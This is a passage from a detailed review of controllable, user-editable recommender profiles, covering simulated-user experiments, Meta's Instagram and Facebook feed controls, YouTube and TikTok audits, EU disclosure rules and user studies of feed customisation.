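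The measure compares every matching film with every non-matching film and gives the share of pairs in which the matching film ranks higher. With 50 films of each kind there are 2,500 pairs, and a random ranking orders about half of them correctly.

| Ranking method | Change after asking for more | Change after asking for less |
|---|---|---|
| A language model scores each film | +0.048 | −0.027 |
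| Similarity of profile and film embeddings | +0.064 | +0.047 |

The recommender that compared embeddings responded best to requests for more, but it moved unwanted films up when the user asked to avoid them. The change of 0.047 means that about 118 more of the 2,500 pairs were in the wrong order. An embedding mostly captures what a text is about, and a request for no films in which the dog dies is still about dogs dying. The language model moved such films down, but only enough to leave about 67 fewer pairs in the wrong order. A slightly lower place in the list gives little protection to someone who wants to avoid a distressing scene. Where a reliable list of content warnings exists, a filter that removed every film with the relevant warning would be safer.

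Zhou and colleagues are more positive, concluding that these recommenders generally follow instructions and work well with different ways of making the edit. They attribute some of the weaker results to missing information, because the recommender is given only a film's title and a short description, which rarely includes details such as whether the dog dies. The models were also small and not trained for the task, so the figures are not a limit on what newer models can do.

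But the test was also easier in one way, because half of the 100 films always matched the request, whereas a feed may retrieve no matching posts. Guo and colleagues address this problem on Instagram by retrieving candidates specifically for a newly declared interest.

### Two systems that people also tried

Mysore, Jasim and colleagues (2023), in *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations*, tested their system, LACE, with both simulated edits and real users. LACE recommends scientific papers from a profile of short phrases such as "sentiment analysis". It matches each phrase to the most similar sentences in the user's papers and averages their embeddings, so the same phrase leads to different recommendations for different researchers. Users can reject a phrase to remove its sentences from the calculation, or select it to use only those sentences.

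The simulation made these choices for 280 user-phrase pairs and measured how well the topic was represented in the top 20 recommendations. Selecting a phrase raised this measure from 36.7% to 49.8%, and rejecting one lowered it to 25.9%, so a rejected topic kept most of its presence in the list.

Twenty computer science researchers then used LACE for up to 25 minutes each. They saved the papers they wanted to read, changed their profiles, and looked at the new lists. A score out of 100 for how near the top the saved papers appeared rose from 71.7 to 86.2. The same people also used a simpler system that let them exclude individual papers from the set it used to make recommendations. Its score rose from 69.2 to 82.0, and the difference between the two gains was not statistically reliable.

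In both the simulation and the study, edits changed recommendations in the intended direction. The study also found that people liked the results better, which can't be shown by counting matching papers. Participants had to do a good deal of repair work that the simulation had left out. Before asking for any recommendations, they each deleted about five phrases that were redundant, meaningless or wrong, and added about one. Only 74 per cent of the original phrases were right. The study gives little reason to think that a readable profile works better than letting people remove a few papers.

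These gains may be larger than users would get elsewhere, because the researchers automatically added papers to each person's starting set, partly to make sure it contained some unwanted ones. No participant judged a second list without first making changes, so some of the improvement could also come from growing more familiar with the papers.

Simulated judgements have another use in Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, where they serve as training data. A user types a request such as "I want to see respectful posts with a different perspective than mine". During training, a language model judges whether someone who had made such a request would approve of each of many items, and smaller embedding models learn to reproduce those judgements quickly. The predicted approval then becomes one more term in the recommender's usual formula:

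Value = existing score + w(request) × P(user approves, given the request)

In the invented Instagram example used earlier, a renovation video scored 0.30 and a cookery clip 0.22. If the user asks for more cooking, the predicted approvals might be 0.1 for the renovation video and 0.9 for the cookery clip. With a weight of 0.05 on the request, the scores become 0.305 and 0.265, so the renovation video still ranks first. With a weight of 0.2, they become 0.32 and 0.40, and the cookery clip ranks first. As with α in TEARS, a correct reading of the request changes the ranking only if the designer gives it enough weight.

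Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a site where people log and review films, tried the system. It significantly increased their sense of control and their satisfaction with the recommendations. The study found no drop in engagement, though one this small could miss a moderate drop. It also does not show how often people approved of the items that the language model had approved on their behalf. If the model consistently takes "respectful" to mean bland, the recommender will learn that interpretation and still score well when the same model judges it.

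Other systems let people respond to the explanation of a single recommendation. ELIXIR, by Ghazimatin, Pramanik and colleagues (2021), is an early example. If a film service explains a suggestion by pointing to an earlier film, an objection to that explanation is more informative than a thumbs down, because it concerns the supposed connection between the two films. Mysore and colleagues group ELIXIR with systems that collect a user's feedback on such explanations once and then retrain all or part of the model. They prefer LACE's approach because one phrase covers many items and an edit takes effect without retraining. *User-Controllable Recommendation via Counterfactual Retrospective and Prospective Explanations* (2023) proposed judging controls of this kind by their complexity as well as their accuracy. Complexity is easy to neglect in a simulation because simulated users do not lose patience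 with complicated controls.

### General wishes and concrete requests

The simulated requests name a genre, a topic or a plot event, but people also make more general requests, such as asking for "more thoughtful" posts or telling a chatbot to be factual. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined how closely people's general priorities match what they reward. They used stored data from PRISM, a project in which people rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety, and then talked to several AI models. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers.

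Chen and colleagues first measured each quality from the text of the answers, for example by counting numbers and capitalised words to gauge how factual and informative an answer was. People who said they cared more about a quality did not score answers with more of the matching feature noticeably higher. The researchers then measured the qualities using other participants' opinions of each model. This time, people who cared about factuality tended to give higher scores to models that others found factual, and the same held on average across the seven qualities. The effect was small. A typical difference in priorities corresponded to less than one point on the 100-point scale, while the best and worst answers in a conversation were usually about 52 points apart.

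The stated priorities were informative, but simple counts of words and numbers measured them poorly. Length, which the survey never asked about, mattered far more to the scores. A typical increase in length was associated with 5.6 more points, and people also found longer answers more factual.

Concrete requests were easier to connect to behaviour. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their comments rewarded length less in their other conversations, including later ones. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that someone who asked for brevity every time would not reward length at all.

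A request to be "more factual" is open to interpretation, and a system may respond with longer answers full of figures. "Keep it under 100 words" leaves much less to interpret. Similarly, a feed can probably follow "no videos over ten minutes" more easily than "more thoughtful videos". But even a clear request requires the right data. The recommenders in *SteerEval* had trouble with "no films where the dog dies" because the film descriptions did not include that information.

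A system could also answer a general instruction with a question. If a user asks for thoughtful videos, the system could show two that differ in length and tone and ask which is closer to what they meant. Chen and colleagues recommend asking people directly about observable properties such as length, and checking the answers against later choices.

Even the concrete requests improved predictions very little. A model with no personal information predicted which of two answers a person would score higher 65.8 per cent of the time. Adding the person's comments about features such as length improved this by 0.13 percentage points, and adding their ratings of the general qualities did not improve it. Using a better model of what people like on average improved it by 1.11 points. The 0.13-point figure may be too low, because the software that searched the comments missed roughly four out of five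 requests about length, and most people had only about six conversations. The answers also came from models from late 2023. Still, the gains from edited profiles in *Weights to Words* were small too.

### What a simulated user takes for granted

A simulated user always knows which line of the profile to change. In the TEARS test with plots, GPT-4 was given the description of the target film, whereas a person can hardly ask for the plot of a film they have never heard of. Real users have to start from what looks wrong in the profile, which may be a poor guide. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music listeners that found only a weak relation between how well a profile seemed to represent someone and how well the recommendations based on it performed. A listener could therefore approve a profile that produces bad recommendations, or spend time editing one that already works.

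The edits in these tests are also unusually tidy. In *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026), a program added or removed a colour or a type of clothing in profiles built from H&M customer data. Two language models judged that at least 98 per cent of the edits left the rest of the profile intact. People may be less careful and might, for example, delete a whole paragraph to get rid of one phrase. Zhou and colleagues adjusted some of their wording in advance to make it more effective. They also left out 53 content warnings, many of which the language model had misread or refused to discuss. Some of these may well cover subjects that people particularly want to avoid.

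LACE's simulation tested one variation in wording, replacing a phrase with a near-synonym, such as "document retrieval" for "passage retrieval". This hardly changed the accuracy of its recommendations, but the result doesn't cover vague, contradictory or mistaken instructions. When one language model writes both the profiles and the edits, as in TEARS, the edits match the style the recommender was trained on.

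Whether the person will like the result is the hardest thing to simulate. In the test that swapped favourite genres, a list of 20 bad comedies would get a perfect score as long as the edit asked for comedy. Penaloza and colleagues also measured accuracy, but only with the original summaries. Stored data cannot fill this gap because it records what people chose without any edits, so a recommender that follows a change of taste will look less accurate when tested against the old choices.

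When researchers have tested the same procedure on simulated and real people, as with the driving system QuickLAP and the profile edits in *Weights to Words*, the simulations have tended to overestimate the benefit. LACE is a partial exception because its real users clearly benefited, but its simulation and user study measured different things.

Chen and colleagues report that language models given people's demographic details predict individuals' survey answers no better than simple statistical methods do. A language model playing a particular person may therefore not be a more realistic simulated user than a template. Penaloza and colleagues left a study of TEARS with real users to future work.

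## Deployed feeds: company experiments and outside audits

Since late 2025, Instagram users have been able to read and edit a list of the interests that the app has inferred about them. Instagram's owner, Meta, has published experiments on the system behind this list, which provide evidence from a working feed on questions that researchers had studied with simulated users. The experiments mainly test the last two steps of the correction loop, the update and the change in behaviour. Meta also asked some users whether the displayed inferences were right. All the Instagram figures come from Meta. Independent researchers have tested the controls on YouTube and TikTok by recruiting volunteers or running their own accounts.

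### Instagram's Your Algorithm

Instagram calls the list Your Algorithm. It began testing the feature in October 2025 on Reels, its stream of short videos, according to Social Media Today. That December, it opened the feature to users in the United States (*Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*, 2025). The feature reached the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed on 10 June, and it is now available worldwide in English. A change someone makes in one part of the app also applies to the others.

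The page opens with a short AI-written summary. An example in Hypebeast's *Instagram Launches “Your Algorithm” Controls for Reels* (2025) reads "Lately you've been into creativity, sports hype, fitness motivation, and skateboarding". A list of topics appears below the summary, and users can ask for more or less of each one or type in a new topic. Social Media Today reports that tapping a topic brings up sample videos, which help clarify vague phrases such as "sports hype".

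Instagram also puts labels such as "From Running" on posts it recommends because of a listed interest. Tapping the label leads to more posts on the subject or to the settings. Someone tired of posts about running can therefore correct the interest starting from one of those posts, even if they didn't know that Instagram had a profile of their interests.

People can edit subjects but not much else. When Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, asked for posts from followed accounts, the app replied "no results found". Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, described the complaint behind such requests in an essay quoted by Social Media Today. He wrote that following accounts used to let people shape what they saw, but that this tool "quietly stopped working" as recommendations took over the main feed. PetaPixel's *Instagram Wants to Expand ‘Your Algorithm’ That Curates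 Your Feed* (2026) reports that when he previewed further uses of Your Algorithm later in June, one of the top replies asked Instagram to just show people the accounts they had chosen to follow.

Your Algorithm has no place for a request about who posted something. The obstacle is probably not technical, since Instagram has a record of whom each user follows, whereas it has to estimate whether a video is about painting. Meta offers partial substitutes elsewhere, including a Friends tab in Reels that shows videos a user's friends have made, liked, reposted or commented on, according to Meta's *User Control*.

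### From viewing history to a list of interests

Your Algorithm runs on a system called CLEAR. To build a profile, a language model reads a condensed record of the user's recent activity and proposes interests. The record has to cover a range of subjects, because the last few days of activity might be almost entirely about one football tournament. The model can also propose a plausible interest that the user's history doesn't support, so the software checks each proposal against that history. Guo and colleagues call this step grounding.

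Grounding turns the phrase into an embedding and looks for nearby posts among those the user has interacted with. One search compares posts by their content and another by which posts tend to attract the same people. Posts found by either search count as evidence, and an interest with fewer than three supporting posts stays out of the profile. The evidence also shows when two interests are duplicates. For example, "sourdough" and "home baking" may rest on the same dozen videos for one person and on quite different videos for another.

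Guo and colleagues compared the resulting profiles with reference profiles written by a language model. The three-post rule raised the share of proposed interests that matched the reference from 69.9 to 77.4 per cent, but lowered the share of reference interests that the profiles captured from 46.2 to 28.7 per cent. Meta accepted this loss to keep wrong entries off a page that people read. Users can delete a wrong entry, but they can't react to an interest that the page omits, even though the ordinary recommender may still act on it.

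Meta also uses a small, specially trained model to propose the interests. Its average F1 score was slightly higher than that of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on the first ten interests (0.40 against 0.36), but much lower on whole profiles (0.55 against 0.71). In an earlier comparison, Gemini cost about 216 times as much as a model the size of Meta's, which is hard to justify for a profile that the company has to keep refreshing.

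When 393 users rated 7,261 displayed interests, an average of about 18 each, they judged about 88.5 per cent of them accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41 per cent reflected content they had viewed without being interested in it, 29 per cent reflected a passing interest, and 21 per cent were subjects in which they had no personal interest.

Grounding cannot catch the most common of these errors. If three renovation videos play while the user is answering the door, the history contains three pieces of evidence for an interest in renovation. Guo and colleagues recognise this and treat a person's agreement with an entry as separate from the behaviour that supports it. About 5 per cent of all displayed interests were wrong for this reason. The true figure may be higher, because people may accept a wrong entry if it is plausible or flattering.

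### Carrying an edit into the feed

If a user who has never watched a painting video adds "Painting" to their profile, CLEAR accepts the interest without any evidence. The added interest stays in the profile until the user changes it, while an inferred interest can expire when the activity behind it gets old.

The software then looks for painting videos. It searches by keyword, using versions of the phrase adapted to the user, and for videos whose embeddings are close to that of the phrase. A generative model can supply further candidates. If the user has some history with the subject, the software also looks for videos similar to those they engaged with and keeps only those on the subject. One person who asks for painting may therefore get watercolour lessons and another museum tours.

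These videos still have to compete with everything else in the feed. The ranking formula depends on predicted clicks and likes, which will usually be low for someone with no record of watching painting videos. CLEAR temporarily adds to the scores of videos that match a new interest so that they can compete. It can also reserve a few of the top positions for them, which guarantees that one appears.

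These promotions could flood the feed with painting videos, so CLEAR keeps a running count of how much the user has recently seen of each declared interest, including matching videos picked by the ordinary recommender. It promotes the interest less when the count is high and fetches more videos when the count falls. In a six-day experiment, Meta replaced a daily count with a real-time one and retuned the limits, which lowered its measure of days with flooding by 15.4 per cent. In a separate week-long experiment, a new rule for choosing which interests needed fresh videos raised by 8.34 per cent the share of active interests with a matching video that the user watched for at least three seconds.

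Once the user has watched a few painting videos, those videos join the ordinary viewing history, and the recommender can find more without special treatment. The edit therefore lets the system collect views that support it. This works less well for someone who adds documentaries out of good intentions and then skips them all. The edit stays in the profile, but after an initial period CLEAR fetches new candidates only for interests whose recent views exceed a threshold. The edit may therefore have less effect on the feed over time, as a compromise between what the person asked for and what they watch.

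### Whether the edits took effect

On average, 79.6 per cent of the interests a user added got at least one matching video later the same day. This average excludes people who then viewed ten videos or fewer, since the feed had little chance to respond to them. One match means little for someone who watches a hundred videos, but matching videos made up at least 5 per cent of recommendations for 82.6 per cent of eligible users with a declared interest.

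Because Meta's own software matches videos to interests, Guo and colleagues used a separate AI model to check about 8,000 video-interest pairs twice a week. It classified 87.2 per cent of the matches as on topic, with each video weighted by how often it appeared. Versions of this model agreed with human labels on 93 to 98 per cent of 137 test pairs, although those pairs included an unusually large share of difficult cases.

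A feed sometimes recommends painting videos to people who have not asked for them, so these figures do not show how much effect the edits had. To measure that, Meta randomly assigned users to the full system or to one of four reduced versions, each missing one more part than the last.

| Part removed, in this order | Fall in the share of new interests matched the same day |
|---|---|
| Added score in the ranking | 8.7 points |
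| Reserved top positions | 11.1 points |
| Filters for unwanted content | No measurable change |
| Special retrieval of candidates | 13.7 points |
| All of these together | 33.5 points |

The order in which Meta removed the parts affects how the total of 33.5 points is split between them, but not the total itself. If Meta had removed the special retrieval first, the added score and the reserved positions would have had fewer painting videos to promote, and much of their effect might have been attributed to retrieval.

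If the full system matches about 80 per cent of new interests on the same day, the feed without any of these parts would still match about 46 per cent. The estimate is rough because the experiment used a slightly narrower definition of a match. It suggests that many people ask for things they were already getting, and that a high delivery rate overstates the effect of an edit.

In the most reduced version, people could presumably edit their profiles as usual while the feed took no special account of the edits. This is close to the test that would distinguish a useful control from a placebo. Hsu and colleagues thought such a test would rarely be ethical on a real platform. Comparing the two groups' satisfaction would have been very informative, but Guo and colleagues report only whether matching videos arrived.

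Meta also reports no comparison with users who could not see the profile, so its results do not show whether seeing what the system had inferred helped people give better instructions. An empty box inviting people to type in their interests might have worked just as well. The laboratory experiments on profile edits, which found small gains in accuracy, remain better evidence on that point.

### Asking to see less

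Meta has published less about people removing interests than about people adding them. Meta's standard filter removes videos in the same automatically generated group as the unwanted interest. In a separate randomised experiment, Meta also lowered the ranking of similar videos outside that group. The share of suppressed interests that reappeared the same day was 11.8 per cent lower than with the filter alone. The reduction was 21.8 per cent after one week, 15.3 per cent after two weeks and 24.0 per cent after four.

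These are relative reductions, and Guo and colleagues do not give the absolute rates. If 50 of every 100 suppressed interests had reappeared under the old filter, about 44 would do so under the new arrangement. If only 5 had reappeared, the problem was already small. A user who asks not to see reality television probably expects to see none, so how much still appears matters more to them than the improvement.

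The experiment confirms that a group-based filter lets some unwanted material through. One system could easily group a video of a chef arguing with his family under cookery, and another under reality television. The film recommenders that Zhou and colleagues tested were likewise worse at handling requests for less of something than requests for more.

### More likes and less viewing time

Meta's evidence on whether people enjoyed the videos they had asked for is mixed. Among users with at least one declared interest, the like rate was 11.55 per cent for recommendations that matched an interest and 9.90 per cent for others. Users tapped to ask for more of the same kind of content 6.44 times for every tap asking for less on matching videos, compared with 2.95 times on the rest. But they were also 1.6 percentage points more likely to skip a matching video within three seconds, and they spent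 10 per cent less time on each.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's distinction between automatic and deliberate actions may explain this. Tapping "like" takes a small decision, while letting a video run takes none, so people may have been getting more of what they wanted and less of what merely held their attention. Alternatively, the system may choose weaker videos for a new interest because it has little evidence about it. Some users may also have tapped "like" to teach the feed. Meta compared different videos without assigning them at random, so its figures cannot show which explanation is right.

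Matching recommendations had a like rate 1.9 times that of videos people had opened from Instagram's search results. Viewing time was 26 per cent longer, and the rate of quick skips was 8.4 points lower. Search results may be a weak baseline, because people looking for a particular clip will skip many others before they find it.

A 10 per cent loss of viewing time per video would be expensive for Meta if declared interests filled most of the feed. Social Media Today also calls the feature a risk, because recommendations drive the growth in use of Meta's apps, though it expects few people to bother with the settings. The designers decide how much a declared interest adds to a video's score and how many positions to reserve for it, so they can limit the loss of viewing time without refusing anyone's edits.

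### Shape Your Feed

*Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a second system from Meta, which lets people give feedback in more ways. They can speak or type to Meta's AI assistant, give topics or free text on a settings page, or tap short suggestions that a language model writes for each post. Someone who dislikes a post about a new phone might be able to indicate whether they dislike phones in general, product reviews or the author's style. A written profile then records the person's likes and dislikes.

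Another language model, small enough to respond in about a third of a second, reads this profile alongside the candidate posts. It gives each post an alignment score, which is positive if the post fits something the user asked for and negative if it fits something they asked to avoid. The software deletes posts whose alignment is below a threshold and ranks the others by a blend:

final score = α × alignment + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

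This resembles the blend in TEARS, except that it combines two scores instead of two embeddings. The threshold matters because the blend alone may not lower the rank of posts the user has asked to see less of. In an invented example, α is 0.3 and the user has asked for less clickbait. A clickbait post with an alignment of −0.3 and a predicted engagement of 0.6 gets a final score of 0.33. An ordinary post with an alignment of 0 and a predicted engagement of 0.4 gets 0.28, so the clickbait ranks higher unless the threshold removes it.

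Meta's existing predictions would not have reflected these stated wishes. Meta already estimated how likely a user was to tap "Show less" on a post, but at the 90th percentile this estimate was slightly higher for posts that matched the requests in the user's written profile (0.208) than for posts that did not (0.199).

Xu and colleagues report that their alignment model is 98.85 per cent accurate, but high accuracy is easy to achieve on this task because most posts match nothing in a user's profile. A program that always answered "no match" would usually be right. On 1,029 examples that people had labelled, the model was 95.8 per cent accurate. Its other scores imply that only about 87 of those examples were matches, so always answering "no match" would have been about 91.5 per cent accurate. The model found three quarters of the real matches, and about a quarter of the matches it reported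 were wrong.

The live experiment ran for several months on a random sample of adult users in the United States and Canada. Participants could give feedback only by tapping suggestions. Suggestions specific to a post received 76 per cent of the taps when they appeared beside standard ones such as "spam". Another group received the new suggestions without the accompanying changes to profiles and ranking.

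| Change from the existing feed | Suggestions only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the feedback controls | +3.30% | +2.90% |
| Posts dismissed | +0.68% | −1.70% |
| Posts disliked | −0.13% | −2.74% |
| Viewing of new interests | −0.03% | +0.16% |

All the changes under the full system are statistically significant. With the suggestions alone, only the rise in clicks is.

This is a stronger test of a control than most because both groups had the same new suggestions to tap. If being asked for their opinion had been enough to make people less critical of the feed, dislikes should have fallen in both groups, but they fell only when the feedback changed the feed. Dislikes are also a closer measure of satisfaction than which posts were delivered, although a person can stop disliking posts without starting to enjoy them. The experiment did not test whether showing people their inferred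 preferences helped, since nobody had to look at a profile to tap a suggestion.

The improvements are small, partly because they are averages over everyone in the experiment, including people who gave no feedback. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these people mostly get the ordinary ranking. The overall fall of 2.74 per cent could reflect a much larger fall among people who used the suggestions, but the overall figure cannot show how large.

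In October 2026, Meta brought Your Algorithm to Facebook with a feature that looks much like these suggestions. After a user taps "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked, and they can answer in their own words, according to Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026). Meta says recommendations respond within the same session, but it reports no results in its announcement.

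### Audits of YouTube's buttons

Before any of these systems existed, two audits tested whether YouTube's simpler buttons worked. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published *Does This Button Work?* by Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky in 2022. Their 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Depending on the volunteer's group, pressing it sent YouTube a dislike, "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel", a request to remove a video from the watch history or, in the control group, nothing.

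The extension recorded more than half a billion recommendations. Ricks and McCrosky used a machine-learning model to find those that resembled a video the volunteer had rejected, and compared each group with the control group. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of these unwanted recommendations, removal from the history 29 per cent, dislikes 12 per cent and "Not interested" 11 per cent.

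"Not interested" performed much better in the second audit. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used automated accounts instead of volunteers. Each account first watched many videos on one topic, until the topic filled more of its home page, and then repeatedly used a single method to try to remove it. Pressing "Not interested" on recommended videos worked best, removing 88 per cent of the topic's recommendations from the home page on average. None of the methods had much effect on the recommendations beside a video.

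The gap between 11 and 88 per cent probably reflects differences between the tests more than any change at YouTube. The automated accounts had a single strong interest and rejected it repeatedly. Mozilla's volunteers had years of mixed viewing history, and may have rejected one video and moved on. The audits also measured different things, since Mozilla looked for videos similar to a rejected one while Liu, Wu and Resnick measured a topic's share of the home page. A user who kept rejecting a topic could apparently clear it from the home page, but an occasional click did little.

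Both results describe YouTube's recommender at the time of testing and may no longer hold, because YouTube can change it at any time without announcing it. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of TikTok were hard to reproduce and that their findings were valid only for a short time.

### The return of an unwanted topic on TikTok

In a newer audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's controls through the mobile app, which most TikTok users prefer to the website. They ran the experiment on simulated phones, five times each for the topics of cooking, fitness and sports betting. In the first phase, an account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through 200 videos on the For You page, TikTok's main feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest.

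The researchers then cloned the account by sending TikTok the same For You viewing history from several new accounts, so that any later difference between their feeds would come from how each clone behaved next. For another 200 videos, some clones skipped everything, while others watched the videos on the topic and marked each one "Not Interested".

Both methods reduced the topic's share of the feed. "Not Interested" usually worked better than skipping, even though the accounts using it had watched each video before rejecting it, and TikTok normally treats watching as a sign of interest. But the option is hard to find, because users have to hold a finger down on the video or look in the Share menu.

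In the last phase, some of the clones went back to watching videos on the topic. Many of their feeds soon filled with it again, which Kaplan and colleagues call a relapse. This happened less often with sports betting than with cooking or fitness.

For cooking, a relapse may be what the user wants, because someone who starts watching recipes again has quite possibly changed their mind. Someone trying to give up gambling is more like the owner of the smart pantry and needs the earlier instruction to hold when they give in and watch a betting video. "Not Interested" is poorly suited to this, since the user applies it to one video at a time and never states that the whole topic is unwelcome. CLEAR stores such a statement, and Meta says a suppressed interest stays suppressed until the user changes it.

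An outside test of that claim would be valuable. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* noted in 2025 that there were no audits of Instagram or YouTube Shorts. Researchers could clone an account, suppress reality television on only one of the two copies, play a few clips on both, and count what each feed showed next. This would measure the rate at which suppressed interests return. Automated accounts cannot enjoy or dislike a feed, so a test of satisfaction would still need volunteers.

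### What the law requires

Auditors have to infer how a feed works partly because platforms disclose so little. Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, sets a minimum for disclosure. A platform that uses a recommender system must describe the system's main parameters in its terms and conditions, in plain and intelligible language. The description must explain why people see particular suggestions, including at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Small companies are exempt.

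The platform must also describe any options people have for changing or influencing those parameters. If it offers several ways of ordering the feed, people must be able to choose between them at any time, directly from the part of the interface where the feed appears.

Article 27 requires platforms to explain how their recommenders work in general, but not what they have inferred about each user. A company could comply by disclosing that viewing time is an important criterion, without telling a user that it has inferred she likes true crime. The article also does not require platforms to create new options. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. A user who chooses that version avoids the inferences but still cannot correct them.

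Since December 2026, Instagram users aged 13 to 17 in most US states have had a similar option. They can switch their home feed or Reels to posts from accounts they follow, in order of date, as Infobae reported in *Instagram dejará que los adolescentes desactiven el algoritmo* (2026). Meta agreed to this in a settlement with 51 attorneys general, without admitting wrongdoing. Adults do not get the same choice, according to Bell's *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* (2026).

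Because people cannot use a control they have never noticed, the settlement also requires Meta to offer the choice to every new teenage account within ten days of identifying it. Meta must repeat the offer every 90 days, unless the teenager turns the reminders off, and may not preselect an answer. Article 27 requires only that the choice be easy to reach.

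## Interviews, surveys and field trials: whether people notice, understand and use corrections

A control that is easy to reach doesn't help someone who hasn't noticed an error, can't say what is wrong, or opened the app to relax. Company experiments and audits reveal little about such people, because Meta mostly measured what happened after an edit and the auditors decided in advance what to reject. Interviews, surveys and prototype trials give better evidence on the middle steps of the correction loop, in which a person notices a wrong inference and gives an instruction. But in most of these studies a researcher introduced the controls, so participants probably used them more readily than they would have at home.

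### Noticing that something is wrong

*A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications* (Eiband, Völkel and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 study of Facebook users by Eslami and colleagues, in which 62.5 per cent of participants did not know that software selected the posts in their feed. An Instagram user who sees the label "From Running" on a post today has a much better clue that software selected it.

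However, people can know that software picks their posts without knowing which of its inferences are wrong. In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) studied how people find out. Their system, also called Pilot, runs on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds for its users. It combines button presses, filters and any language model suggestions the user accepts into one list of preferences, and ranks posts from that list using fixed rules.

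Ten people tried three versions of Pilot in sessions of about 75 minutes. The simplest had buttons on each post for requesting more or fewer posts like it. The middle version let people read and edit the list, add filters for keywords and authors, and type requests in ordinary language. The fullest version also labelled the topics in each post, explained why the post had appeared, and let people adjust numerical weights and undo earlier changes.

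Six of the ten discovered a problem by reading the feed, and each time the feed had gone too far in the direction they had asked for. One person asked for a few posts about food and got little else. The buttons-only version showed what it had recorded after every press, but only about half the participants treated this as information about the system. One took it for an ordinary notification, such as an alert about a new like. People can therefore miss an inference shown on screen and notice the error only later in the feed, which doesn't show the cause.

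People find it easier to judge an inference when asked about it. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of thousands of users of a video platform in the United States. The researchers grouped similar videos that each person had recently watched, and a language model labelled each group. Over 80 per cent of respondents said the label summarised the videos very or extremely closely, while 71 per cent were strongly interested in watching more on the topic. The gap suggests that some labels described the videos well without describing what the viewer wanted.

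The main complaints were about interests inferred from occasional viewing, outdated interests, repetitive labels and missing interests. CLEAR requires three supporting posts for each interest, which should reduce the number of interests wrongly inferred from one or two videos.

### Finding the right instruction

People who notice a problem still have to tell the system what it is. When they had only Pilot's buttons, eight of the ten participants at some point reacted to something other than a post's topic, and the buttons could not convey that. One asked for fewer posts in a language they couldn't read, and the software inferred that they disliked art and design. Another rejected a post because they didn't trust its source.

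The topic labels inside posts helped most with this. When one post had labels for both Elon Musk and podcasts, a participant could ask for more of one and less of the other. Clicking a label also saves people from having to think of a word.

Keywords often failed because people had a kind of post in mind rather than a particular word. One participant excluded a dietary term and emptied their feed. Switching the rule to match by topic brought back useful posts that merely mentioned the term. Another participant wanted opinion articles, which rarely contain the word "opinion". Six people wanted more variety or balance, but no control could change the overall mix because each acted on individual kinds of post.

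In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this difficulty in describing a feed the articulation gap, and tested whether an interview could close it. They asked 400 online workers to describe a feed they would like. Half of them then answered questions from a language model about the feed's purpose, topics, and qualities such as tone. The rest wrote a second description after reading advice to think about the same things.

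The software used each description to choose and rank Bluesky posts. Participants then saw the feeds from their two descriptions side by side, in random order. The session took about 40 minutes.

| How people produced the second description | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the original feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

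The difference between the groups was modest but statistically significant. People who did the interview also liked 56 per cent of the posts in the new feed and disliked 22 per cent, compared with 50 and 28 per cent in the original. Written advice did not reliably change how people rated the posts.

A specific question seems to help more than a general reminder. One participant had asked for scores, injury reports and trade rumours without naming a sport, and the original feed was mostly about soccer. The interviewer asked which leagues mattered, the participant named four, and they liked the new feed much more. The interview took longer than the written exercise, but people found it no more mentally demanding and slightly less frustrating.

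Extra detail could also make a feed worse. Some people found the feed built from the interview repetitive. A Star Wars fan got posts unrelated to Star Wars, probably because the software had at most 20,000 posts to choose from and few of them satisfied every request.

### Suggestions that shape the answer

Participants often adopted the interviewer's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them. Popowski and colleagues conclude that people partly form their preferences during the interview, so a suggestion can change what someone wants as well as help them express it.

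The ratings are consistent with this. People who did the interview rated the posts in their original feed lower than the other group did. In the statistical model, this difference (0.31) was slightly larger than the new feed's advantage over the original (0.25). The interviewed group therefore seems to have liked its new feed about as much as the other group liked its original one.

Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people more exacting because it prompted them to reflect on what they wanted. This is useful if the questions brought out wishes people already had, but it is less clear that the interview helped if it made them care about details they would never have missed. A single session can't distinguish these possibilities, or rule out that some people recognised the feed they had worked harder on and rated it generously.

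The interviewer did not show people anything inferred from their past behaviour, so the experiment tested only how to get a better instruction from them. In a deployed feed, the same kind of question could follow a tap on "Not interested", when the person has an example in front of them. Designers would need to make the suggestions easy to reject.

### Why people leave known errors alone

Three of the ten people in the Pilot study saw a fault, knew how to fix it, and chose not to. One of them said they wouldn't bother if they had to do it every time they pressed a button. Five people said that curating a feed conflicted with their reasons for opening one. Others said it depended on the subject. One would put a lot of work into a feed of research papers but little into one about travel or food.

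Four people found a simpler version of Pilot more demanding than one with more controls, mostly because they had to repair the simpler version's mistakes. Not knowing whether a button would do what they meant bothered them more than the number of buttons. However, only one person said the controls interfered with reading in the simplest version, compared with three in the middle version and five in the fullest.

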